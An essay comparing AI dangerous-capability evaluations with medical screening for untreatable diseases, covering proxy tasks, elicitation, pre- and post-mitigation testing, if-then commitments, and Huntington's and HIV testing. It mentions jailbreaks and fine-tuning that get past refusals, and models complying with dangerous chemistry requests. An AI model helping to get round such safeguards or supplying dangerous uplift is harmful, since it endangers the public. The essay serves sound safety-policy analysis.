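# Should dangerous capability evaluations run when no mitigation exists for what they find?

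## What dangerous capability evaluations and medical screening are

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a pathogen. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on the most capable models, usually before release. The usual response to a bad result is to strengthen the model's protections, restrict who can use it or withhold it, but sometimes nobody knows how to protect a model well enough. Medicine has a similar problem with screening, which means checking apparently healthy people for disease. Doctors have argued since the 1960s about whether to screen for diseases that have no treatment, and their debate has produced a vocabulary and a body of evidence.

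### How an evaluation runs

In this field, "capability" means potential. *FUSE*, a framework for comparing models (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes it from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filters on the model's output. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a skill as dangerous only when it eases a constraint that was actually limiting an attacker. For example, a clear explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone who has no centrifuges.

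*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for dangerous capability evaluations. Evaluators pick a route to harm, design proxy tasks for it, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, this triggers some action.

Evaluators start by specifying a threat, which includes a kind of person, the harm that person might cause, and the obstacles to causing it. Suppose the person has an undergraduate science degree and wants to make a known virus. Biologists might advise that such people usually fail at the laboratory work rather than the theory. The evaluators then want to know whether the model can help such a person succeed at that work.

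Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because the test would consist of making one. They use a proxy task instead, such as answering questions about why an experiment failed, or a laboratory exercise that requires similar techniques but uses a harmless organism. The proxy is generally easier than the real task, or a necessary part of it, so a model that fails the proxy presumably cannot do the real task either. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this inference fails if there is another way to cause the same harm that doesn't involve the proxy task. A model that passes an easier proxy may also still be unable to do the real task.

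The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. A user might get the answer with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past the refusals, and a thief who had copied the model's weights (its numerical parameters) could train the refusals away. Developers therefore often test a version that seldom refuses. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a "low-refusal" model. Developers may also give the model better prompts, tools such as web search, more computing time per question, or extra training on the subject of the test.

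The effort put into elicitation makes a large difference to the score. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's early tests, Phuong (2024) reported that a few weeks of elicitation improved results by about 30%. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, according to the policy text in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

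The evaluators then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires a specified action. Thresholds are usually described in words, so a test score does not directly show whether a model has reached one. For example, no practice exercise can settle whether a model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates. A model meets this threshold if, with no human help, it finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and builds working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

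In biology, developers often compare novices using the model with human experts. If the novices still perform well below the experts, developers conclude that the obstacle is still there. The results are harder to interpret when there is no such gap. Explaining a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. The company could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high.

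Finally, the developer reports the result to its managers and, in varying detail, to the public and governments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

### Formats and evaluators

Question sets are the easiest format to run. A computer can put thousands of questions on virology or chemistry to a model and mark the answers, and evaluators can repeat the test on every new version. A high score shows that a model knows the subject, but knowledge is only one of the things needed to cause harm. Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics and found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they kept refusing when a user persisted.

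Evaluators mostly test hacking in simulated environments, because a model can act there much as it would on a real network. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is more ambitious. It imitates a network, often with many machines, and the model must find its own way from one to the next. These exercises may still leave out much of what makes a real attack hard, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that capture-the-flag tasks cover only limited aspects of real threats.

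Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group the model and internet access, give a control group only internet access, and compare their results. CSIS describes two such trials in biology. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the control group's odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. (Odds differ from probability, so if one in ten of the control group had succeeded, this would mean about one in three of the group with the model.) The other trial tested models from mid-2025 with 153 people in a laboratory and found no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. Writing a plan and carrying it out are different proxies, so either result alone would mislead a reader. Laboratory trials are also slow. Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time one finishes.

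Developers tend to begin with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the cheap ones don't rule out a danger. A new model that scores consistently below an older one already judged safe may need no further testing. If the new model scores higher, evaluators check whether it can overcome the specific obstacles to an attack that experts have named. If it seems to overcome all of them, evaluators may simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish.

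Developers run most of these tests themselves, since they hold the unreleased models and can make the low-refusal versions. Governments also have their own evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute. According to CSIS, the institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months. Independent groups include METR, a research nonprofit that lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. The companies give METR access to their models, so what an outside group can test depends a good deal on what a developer lets it see.

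### If-then commitments

Most developers' policies connect test results to responses through if-then commitments, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls them. If a model has a specified capability, the developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model.

The Carnegie Endowment works through one if-then example in detail. If a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, then its developer must meet two conditions. The developer may offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

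Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can sign the same commitment. The sceptics expect to do little more than run the tests. The commitment also gives engineers a deadline. If a company expects its models to reach the threshold in two years, it knows roughly when the protections have to work. Developers try to set their tests to trigger while the model is still some way short of the dangerous level, so that the protections can be ready in time. Phuong described Google DeepMind's tests as working this way, with protections to follow once a test triggered.

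METR counted twelve developers that had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". The company says it will not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On paper, then, a developer would wait if the necessary safeguards did not exist.

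A company that promises to wait for protections may not do so. Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that structure with one that separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its reasons included the ambiguity of the thresholds and the possibility that no single company could build the protections the highest levels would require.

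### Screening

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms in order to find disease early. Cornel, Rigter and colleagues (2020), in *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases*, stress that screening is offered to people who have not asked for it. Doctors usually run tests because a patient has come to them with a complaint. In screening, a health service approaches people who feel fine and may leave them worse off, so screening needs its own justification. The World Health Organization published ten criteria for it in 1968, one of which is that there should be an accepted treatment.

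The standard example of successful screening is the test for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that affects one to five in 10,000 newborns. The disorder causes irreparable damage, but a special diet started before symptoms appear can prevent that damage. Many countries have tested every newborn's blood for the disorder for more than fifty years.

Dangerous capability evaluations are more like screening than diagnosis. Developers run them before anyone has reported an attack, on models that may turn out to be harmless. The counterpart of diagnosis would be investigating after an attack whether a model had helped.

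Four measures describe how a screening test performs. In a hypothetical example, a clinic tests 1,000 people, ten of whom have a disease but no symptoms yet.

| Test result | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total | Lead time for those with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 9 | 99 | 108 | 3 years |
| Negative | 1 | 891 | 892 | None |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, here nine out of ten, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people who are not ill whom the test clears, here 891 out of 990, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. Only nine of the 108 people who test positive are ill, so it is about 8%.

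The gap arises because healthy people so outnumber sick people that a small error rate among the healthy produces most of the positive results. If doctors give the same test to 1,000 patients who already have suggestive symptoms, and 200 of them have the disease, the test flags 180 people correctly and 80 wrongly. The positive predictive value rises to 69%, even though the test's error rates are the same.

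Lead time is the interval between when a test detects a harm and when the harm would otherwise have become apparent. In the table, the nine detected patients have a lead time of three years, because without the test they would have gone to a doctor with symptoms three years later. The tenth patient, whom the test missed, gets no warning. Lead time is valuable if a treatment works better early. If no treatment exists and the patients can't use the time for anything else, they live as long as they would have without the test and know about their disease for three more years.

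All four measures carry over to AI, but only roughly. Sensitivity becomes the share of dangerous models that an evaluation flags, and lead time becomes the time between the test result and the day an attack would have revealed the capability anyway. A clinic can count its errors over thousands of patients, but evaluators see only a few frontier models a year, and for many of those nobody ever learns whether they were dangerous.

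### The question

The hard case is one where a test is possible, a positive result is plausible, and no adequate safeguard is ready. Safeguards are protections built into a model or its service, such as refusal training, filters and account bans. A positive finding under these conditions is a detection-only result, meaning the evaluators learn that the model has a dangerous capability but the developer has no adequate safeguard for it. If an adequate safeguard existed, the developer could use the if-then design to decide what to do. If a positive result were very unlikely, there would be little reason to spend money on the test. When all three conditions hold, it is much less clear whether the developer should run the evaluation.

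Developers now face this in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls; eleven days later it was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether some of their companies' unreleased models could be released safely.

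## The rule against screening without a treatment, and what counts as a mitigation

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, by J. M. G. Wilson, a British medical officer, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Screening was growing quickly at the time, and doctors disagreed about cervical smears and about regular check-ups for company executives. Wilson and Jungner tried to set out, in ten criteria, when a health service should look for disease.

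### The ten principles

Three of the principles concern the disease itself. It should be an important health problem, it should have a recognisable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops. A disease can be important without being common, and Wilson and Jungner gave phenylketonuria as an example. Multiple sclerosis was a poor candidate for screening because it had no recognisable early stage.

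Two principles are that the test should be suitable and that it should be acceptable to the people who take it. For example, doctors tried screening for stomach cancer by X-raying people who had swallowed barium, but gave this up because of the radiation, the discomfort and the time it took.

Three more cover what happens after a positive result. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities to diagnose and treat the people who test positive, and agreement among doctors on whom to treat. The remaining two concern the whole programme. Its cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending, and testing should continue over time, because a single campaign finds only the people who have the disease at the time.

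Wilson and Jungner called the ability to treat the disease "perhaps the most important" of these requirements. Their reason was the medical rule of first doing no harm. If nobody has shown that early treatment helps, telling people about their condition gives them no advantage and may hurt them. Lung cancer was one of their examples. In at least one survey, patients whose cancer was found on a routine X-ray had prospects that were little or no better than those of patients who came in later with symptoms. Wilson and Jungner doubted that mass X-rays were useful for lung cancer and preferred to warn the public about cigarettes.

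They did not apply the rule strictly. They accepted screening for clear cases of diabetes because most doctors believed that early treatment changed the outcome, though nobody knew whether it did. They offered the list as "guides to planning case-finding" and said they used the word "principles" for convenience.

They used "case-finding" to mean testing people so that the sick ones can be treated. They distinguished it from a survey, in which researchers test people to learn how common a disease is and how it develops. The ten principles apply to case-finding. A survey can be justified without a treatment because its purpose is to produce knowledge that a later programme would need.

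### Later revisions

Others have rewritten Wilson and Jungner's list many times. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2008) gathered more than 50 lists of screening criteria. Most of the criteria overlapped with the original ones, including the need for an effective intervention. Genetic testing had led some authors to widen the definition of an intervention so that it could include parents' reproductive choices.

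The review also produced ten newer criteria, which Cornel and colleagues reprint, none of which mentions treatment. They include scientific evidence that the programme works, informed choice for the people tested, and overall benefits that outweigh the harm. Andermann and colleagues meant them to be used with the older criteria, and combined the two sets in a longer guide for policymakers. Used alone, the newer criteria would allow screening for an untreatable disease if the test did enough good in some other way.

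Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, found 41 lists containing 367 different principles. They condensed these into twelve and asked a small international panel of screening experts to rate them. The resulting list replaces "accepted treatment" with an "agreed on course of action" for people who test positive, which must still change the course of the disease and improve outcomes. More importantly for this question, Dobrow and colleagues count benefits and harms to society as well as to the people tested.

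Webster, Gaviglio and colleagues (2025), in *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025*, still use the original list as the framework for testing newborns, and they interpret "treatment" narrowly. A treatment has to reduce illness and death in the baby who is tested. Medical monitoring can count, but helping the parents plan later pregnancies cannot. Forman, Coyle and colleagues (2012), in *Screening criteria*, complained that many people treat the 1968 list with "almost biblical reverence", although its authors expected others to adapt it.

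### The argument for the rule

The case against screening without a treatment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors offer screening to people who feel well and have not asked for it, so they need good evidence that it does more good than harm.
2. The test has costs, and so does knowing the result.
3. If there is no treatment, nothing offsets those costs.
4. Therefore, doctors should not screen for diseases they cannot treat.

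The epidemiologists Cochrane and Holland defended premise 1 in a passage that Skrabanek (1991) quotes in *Screening for Disease*. They argued that a doctor whose patient asks for help is not to blame for gaps in medical knowledge, but a doctor who offers screening should have conclusive evidence that it can change the course of the disease for a significant share of those tested.

One objection to premise 1 is that some people ask to be screened. Skrabanek replies that they ask because they believe the test is valuable, and that doctors have a duty to tell them if it isn't. This is a good reply when the person is mistaken about the test, but it is weaker when someone knows there is no treatment and wants the answer anyway, as some people at risk of Huntington's disease do.

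Premise 2 is easier to support. Wilson and Jungner reported that a set of nine tests in Cortland County, New York, cost $14.55 a person in 1960. A British family doctor received about $3 a year for each patient seen, to cover all their care. Positive results then create more work. Researchers who screened a sample of adults in Baltimore found some abnormality in 63% of them. Knowledge can also be a burden by itself. Skrabanek cited an estimate that, for each woman mammography helped, 18 gained only "extra cancer years", meaning more time knowing they had an incurable disease.

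But these burdens vary a lot and can be small. A laboratory can test one spot of a newborn's blood for many disorders, and Webster and colleagues accept that adding another may cost very little. A family doctor can record a doubtful result without worrying the patient with it. So premise 2 is true, but how much it matters depends on the test.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, because a test can be useful without a cure. It can protect other people. Health services first introduced chest X-rays mainly to stop tuberculosis from spreading, and secondarily to help the infected person. HIV tests had a similar use before there were effective drugs. A test can also help a family. Cornel and colleagues give the example of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where an early diagnosis may spare a child a long series of hospital visits and unnecessary tests.

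Critics object to counting benefits to the family. *Exome/Genome-Wide Testing in Newborn Screening* (Rahimzadeh, Friedman and colleagues, 2022) argues that screening a baby for the parents' sake uses the child as an instrument. If the parents need the information, doctors can test the parents.

Screening may also produce the evidence that justifies it. In 1983, researchers in New Zealand added cystic fibrosis to the newborn blood test as a research project, although there was no fully effective treatment. The Ministry of Health was reluctant to continue it, but patient groups lobbied and politicians made it permanent. By the end of 2010, the programme had made early treatment possible in 354 cases, and research in Australia and elsewhere had found that screening brought good clinical benefits.

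Forman and colleagues conclude that nobody could have been certain of those benefits before screening began. Several of them work for organisations that campaign for newborn screening or for people with rare disorders, and they admit that treatments improved over the same period, so it isn't clear how much early detection contributed. Doctors could also offer these children some treatment from the start. The case is therefore better evidence for screening when a partial treatment exists than when there is none.

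Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would cover only routine programmes. Wilson and Jungner rejected mass X-rays for lung cancer but supported continued efforts to find it early in heavy smokers. Webster and colleagues allow a carefully designed, time-limited trial of screening when a disorder looks like a promising candidate but the evidence is missing.

The argument depends heavily on what "treatment" means. If it means a cure for the person tested, premise 3 is false, as tuberculosis shows. If it means anything that reduces harm to anyone, premise 3 is close to true, but then very few conditions are untreatable. The word "mitigation" raises the same problem in AI.

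### The principles applied to AI

The table applies the ten principles to dangerous capability evaluations in the case where no adequate safeguard is ready. Two entries draw on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which describes the science of evaluating AI capabilities as nascent and notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after deployment. The entry on agreed policy draws on *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls.

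| Principle | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is important | Met | A major cyberattack or an engineered pathogen could do severe harm, even if such events are rare. |
| There is an accepted treatment | Unmet | The developer has no adequate safeguard, though withholding the model may still reduce the harm. |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Unmet | Large developers can run the tests, but their security controls may not be ready, and outside evaluators depend on them for access. |
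| There is a recognisable early stage | Met | A developer can usually test a model before anyone outside the company uses it. |
| There is a suitable test | Unmet | Evaluators have to use proxy tasks, and a low score may only mean that elicitation was poor. |
| The test is acceptable to the population | Not applicable | This principle protects people from painful or intrusive tests, and here the subject of the test is a model. |
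| The natural history is understood | Unmet | Nobody can reliably predict how often, or how soon, a capability will lead to an attack. |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Met | Leading developers have published thresholds and responses, although each company can rewrite its own. |
| The cost is in proportion | Unmet | A positive result may delay a valuable product, and there is no good estimate of the harm the delay would prevent. |
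| Testing continues over time | Met | Developers test successive models and can retest an old one when elicitation improves. |

Five unmet principles don't settle whether the evaluations should run, because established medical programmes have failed the same list. In 1991, Skrabanek concluded that screening for breast cancer, cervical cancer and heart disease risk factors did not meet the criteria and should stop. Many countries still screen for all three, so either those countries are wrong or the list is too strict.

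Running more evaluations can also help with two of the failures, the lack of a suitable test and the poor understanding of how capabilities lead to harm. These evaluations would serve the purpose of a medical survey. Wilson and Jungner advised against mixing surveys with case-finding. A case-finding programme has to decide in advance who counts as ill, which is often what the survey is meant to find out. AI developers routinely mix the two by using one set of tests both to learn what a model can do and to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. This helps explain why Anthropic found it hard to draw conclusions when its models passed most of its quick biology tests.

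### Four responses to a positive result

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the expected harm from a capability. AI companies often use the word more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum defines "frontier mitigations" as protective measures that developers implement on their models. Under that definition, a developer could truthfully report having no mitigation even if it still had several useful ways to respond.

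One response is to change the model: developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, try to make a trained model "unlearn" it, or train the model to refuse certain requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) cautions that researchers are still working out how well the first two methods work. A user may be able to restore the missing knowledge by including it in a prompt or training the model further. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak can still extract it.

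A developer can instead limit access by serving only customers it has vetted, as Anthropic did in its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, or by filtering requests and banning accounts. These measures work only while the developer controls the weights, and they shut out some people with good reasons to use the model.

A developer can also stop or delay, as many if-then commitments require when protections are missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's rule for its "Critical" level, which was to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards that would meet the required standard. This condition is weaker than it may seem, because a company can specify a safeguard before it has one that works.

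The last response is to prepare the people at risk. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides this into three kinds, according to when it takes effect. Suppose many people have a model that can break into hospital networks. The police could deter attacks by prosecuting the people who try them (avoidance). Hospitals could fix the flaws in their software so that attacks fail or do less damage (defence), and keep backups so that they recover quickly (remedy). None of this requires a change to the model, or even the developer's cooperation once the hospitals know what to expect.

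Even when an evaluation finds a danger with no known fix, the developer can delay release and other people can prepare. So "no mitigation exists" is almost never literally true before release. The important question is how much harm the remaining measures would prevent, and what drawbacks they would have.

### Three meanings of "no mitigation exists"

People who say that no mitigation exists may mean that nobody knows of one. For example, researchers might have no method that reliably stops a model from helping a skilled and persistent attacker. A positive result then cannot lead to a fix, but a company may respond to it by holding the model back and paying for research.

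They may instead mean that a mitigation is known but not in place. Medicine treats this as a separate problem, so the 1968 list has one principle about treatment and another about facilities. Wilson and Jungner noted that a national programme of cervical smears would largely involve making sure that women who tested positive could get a diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI's pause on some of its work with Astra was a similar case, because the company already knew which security controls it wanted. A positive result is most useful in this situation, because it gives people a reason to put the known mitigation in place.

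Finally, a mitigation may be known but no longer usable. The main example is a model with open weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The developer may know how to filter requests and ban abusive users, but people who have downloaded the weights can run the model without filters or accounts and train away its refusals. The developer cannot recall their copies, which leaves preparing the people at risk as the main option. Before publishing the weights, the developer could have used any of the four responses, so the timing of the evaluation matters much more for open models than for closed ones.

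### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer has to test its safeguards to find out whether they are adequate. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should evaluate two versions of each model. The "pre-mitigation" version has no safeguards and refuses nothing, so it serves the same purpose as a low-refusal model. The "post-mitigation" version has refusal training, filters or both, and is normally the one that customers use. Testing it shows how often it still helps with dangerous requests.

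If the unprotected version has no dangerous capabilities, the developer can probably release the model, even if it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. Unreliable refusals are still a warning, because later models may need reliable ones. If the unprotected version is dangerous but the protected one refuses consistently, the developer may be able to offer the model through its own service, but should not publish the weights. If the unprotected version is dangerous and the protected one often complies with harmful requests, the developer needs stronger safeguards before deploying the model at all. If it has no stronger safeguards to add, the evaluation has produced a detection-only result.

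Bowen and colleagues demonstrated the method on four models from 2024. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then rewrote some of the questions as openly dangerous requests and kept 39. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on capability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. If 60% is an unacceptable level of capability, then o1 might be safe to offer as a service while GPT-4o is not, a difference that the capability scores alone would not show.

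The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If the acceptable level were 80%, all four models might be suitable for deployment. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call the 60% figure arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, and 39 questions is a small sample, so the exercise is a better illustration of the method than an assessment of the models.

Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model's refusals is useful even after a developer has shown that the model cannot do anything dangerous, because the results help in planning for stronger models. This argument is persuasive here because a developer that tests its safeguards on a harmless model can learn in advance whether they would work if a later evaluation found a dangerous capability.

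When the paper appeared, few companies were reporting tests of both low-refusal and protected versions of their models. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had reported only on low-refusal versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Independent groups and government institutes mostly tested protected versions, possibly because they could not get access to low-refusal ones.

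### Where the comparison with patients is weakest

In most screening, the person who takes the test is also the person the disease threatens. Screening for an untreatable disease is worrying largely because that person may learn something frightening and get nothing in return. Dangerous capability evaluations test a model to protect other people, so this reason for the rule mostly doesn't apply to them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues' objection to screening a child for someone else's benefit mostly doesn't apply either, since companies build models for other people to use. The evaluations still pose some risks to other people. For example, attackers might use a published result to choose which model to try.

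Infectious disease is a closer comparison than cancer. Doctors have long tested people for tuberculosis partly to protect their neighbours, and the test is considered worthwhile even when the patient is hard to cure. Wilson and Jungner wanted screening tests to miss very few cases, in part because someone with undetected tuberculosis can infect others. Missing a dangerous capability could be worse, because a developer may offer the same model to millions of people at once.

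A second difference is that the model has usually not been released. A patient already has the disease when the doctor tests for it, and it will progress even without the test. An unreleased model can do much less damage. Most of the danger comes from the developer's later decision to release it, which the test can inform. Some danger exists before release, because thieves may steal the weights and the company's own staff may use the model. Once a developer has published the weights, the situation is more like the patient's, because harm is already possible and the developer can't undo the publication.

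The developer can also withhold the model, while a doctor has no equivalent power over a disease. This difference is the biggest problem with applying the medical rule directly to AI. It does not make every evaluation worthwhile, because withholding a model deprives the public of its benefits and may not prevent the harm for long. Another company may soon build a model with the same capability, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* predicts that smaller and smaller groups will be able to train advanced systems. In that case, how much good the delay does depends on whether anyone uses it to build safeguards or prepare defences.

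Finally, the company that makes the model, and often tests it, also profits from it. Medicine has conflicts of interest too, but they tend to work in the opposite direction. Skrabanek complained that private clinics made large profits by selling batteries of tests to healthy executives, which is a motive to test too much. An AI developer has a motive to test too little or to interpret the results generously, because a positive result may delay its product. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study, finds that competition between companies could also undermine testing, either by leaving too little money for good tests or by stopping companies from acting on the results.

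A rule against testing without a mitigation would give developers another bad incentive, because they could avoid an unwelcome result by neglecting their safeguards. Doctors who offer a screening test rarely control whether anyone finds a cure, but AI developers decide how much to spend on safeguards.

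## What happened when medicine tested without a cure

Doctors have offered tests for several conditions they could not treat, despite the rule against doing so, and researchers followed some of the people tested. The longest record is of people tested for Huntington's disease.

### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited disorder that slowly destroys parts of the brain, affecting movement, thinking and mood. It usually begins in middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The cause is a short piece of DNA that repeats too many times within one gene. According to *Huntington's disease*, a primer for physicians, unaffected people typically have 18 to 20 repeats and people with the disease have at least 36.

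Researchers found the approximate location of the Huntington's gene in 1983, and clinics began to offer a predictive test in 1986. They could not yet read the gene, so they estimated each person's risk by comparing nearby stretches of DNA across the family. A direct test followed in 1993. Wexler (1992), in *The Tiresias complex*, called Huntington's a model for testing when no treatment is possible, and insisted that clinics needed special training and precautions before they offered the test. No approved drug slows the disease yet. US regulators aim to decide by 1 May 2027 whether to approve a gene therapy that could be the first to do so (HDBuzz, *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*).

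Most people at risk do not take the test. UK clinics carried out 9,407 predictive tests between 1993 and 2014, but only about 17% of people at 50% risk had taken one by the end of that period. The primer attributes this mainly to the lack of a treatment. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* also cites worries about the effect on children, fear of bad news and a decision not to know. The most common reason for taking the test is to reduce uncertainty, and some people want to plan their private lives.

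*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme for a year. The estimated risk of the disease went up for 37 of them, went down for 58 and stayed the same for 40. Everyone had counselling before and after testing. They filled in questionnaires on distress, depression and well-being before testing, and about a week, six months and a year after their results.

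People who got good news became less distressed. People who learned that they would probably develop a fatal disease did not get significantly worse on any measure, and their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. Surprisingly, the people whose risk had not changed had lower well-being at every follow-up than at the start, and after a year they were more depressed than either of the other groups.

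This suggests that uncertainty can be harder to live with than bad news. But 37 people is a small group, and the people whose risk stayed the same may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the test.

Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide* (Almqvist et al., 1999) surveyed testing centres around the world about suicides, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions after a result. Of 4,527 people tested, five killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 were admitted to hospital for psychiatric care, a total of 44 (0.97%).

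It is hard to tell how many of these events the test caused. All five people who killed themselves already had signs of the disease, as did 19 of the other 39. The disease itself seems to raise the risk. *Critical Periods of Suicide Risk in Huntington's Disease* found suicidal thoughts in 9.1% of at-risk people with a normal neurological examination and in 19.8% of those with slight signs. The Almqvist study also had no comparison group of untested people, and the centres may not have heard about every event.

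Still, bad news probably did harm some people. Of the 13 people without signs of the disease who had a severe reaction within a year, 11 had received an increased-risk result. That is more than chance would suggest, because fewer than half of the people in the UK who took the test at 50% risk received such a result.

The feared rise in suicides did not happen, at least among people who had chosen the test and had counselling. That is weak evidence about what would happen if a health service tested everyone at risk, because the four-fifths who don't take the test may include many of the people who would cope worst.

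### The right not to know

Huntington's clinics try to make sure that people are told their result only if they want to know it. In the UK, a person usually attends several consultations, where staff discuss what the test means, who could support them and how they would cope with bad news. They can change their mind at any point before hearing the result. Clinics generally refuse to test healthy children, who can then decide for themselves as adults. These rules protect what ethicists call the right not to know.

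The right not to know is hard to protect within families. Suppose a woman's paternal grandfather had Huntington's, and her father, who is well, has decided against the test. Her risk is 25%. If she tests positive, she must have inherited the gene from her father, so he has it too. He may work this out even if she never tells him, for example if she suddenly decides not to have children.

Knowing a test result can also have a financial cost. British insurers may ask for the result of a predictive Huntington's test when someone applies for more than £500,000 of cover, while a person who has never taken the test has nothing to disclose.

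The argument for a right not to know is persuasive for Huntington's disease, because people who decline testing mostly risk their own future. It is much less persuasive for an infectious disease, because people who don't know they have it can spread it to others.

### HIV

The US Food and Drug Administration licensed the first HIV antibody test in March 1985. It approved the first drug against the virus two years later, and effective drug combinations took about another decade.

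The test was useful straight away, even without a treatment, because blood banks could use it to find infected donations and throw them away. The US Centers for Disease Control estimated that about 12,000 Americans had caught HIV from transfusions before testing began. *Exposure of Patients to Human Immunodeficiency Virus through the Transfusion of Blood Components That Test Antibody-Negative* (Cumming et al., 1989) put the remaining risk at about one in 153,000 per unit of tested blood.

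Testing blood donors for HIV benefited the patients who would have received infected blood. Infected donors got terrible news when no effective drug existed, and they could lose a job, a home or insurance if the result leaked. Some gay organisations advised their members not to take the test. Health departments set up testing sites separate from blood banks, partly so that people would not give blood just to find out whether they were infected.

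In *HIV Antibody Screening*, Bayer, Levine and Wolf (1986) tried to settle which testing programmes were acceptable. They derived a set of conditions from respect for persons, the prevention of harm to others, beneficence and justice. A programme needs an acceptable purpose, and its methods and its use of the results must serve that purpose. The laboratory work must be good. People must know they are being tested and be able to get their results with counselling, and the programme must keep the results confidential.

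Compulsory testing of donated blood met these conditions. It protected patients directly, and anyone who objected could decide not to donate. Bayer, Levine and Wolf were much more doubtful about compulsory testing elsewhere. Workplace testing, for example, could lead to people losing their jobs and would protect almost nobody, because HIV does not spread through ordinary contact at work.

An AI developer is more like the blood donor than the Huntington's patient. A company may prefer not to know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, but strangers would bear most of the risk of its ignorance. Like the donor, the company is at most entitled to refuse the test if it also keeps the product to itself. Even that may be too generous, since someone could steal an unreleased model.

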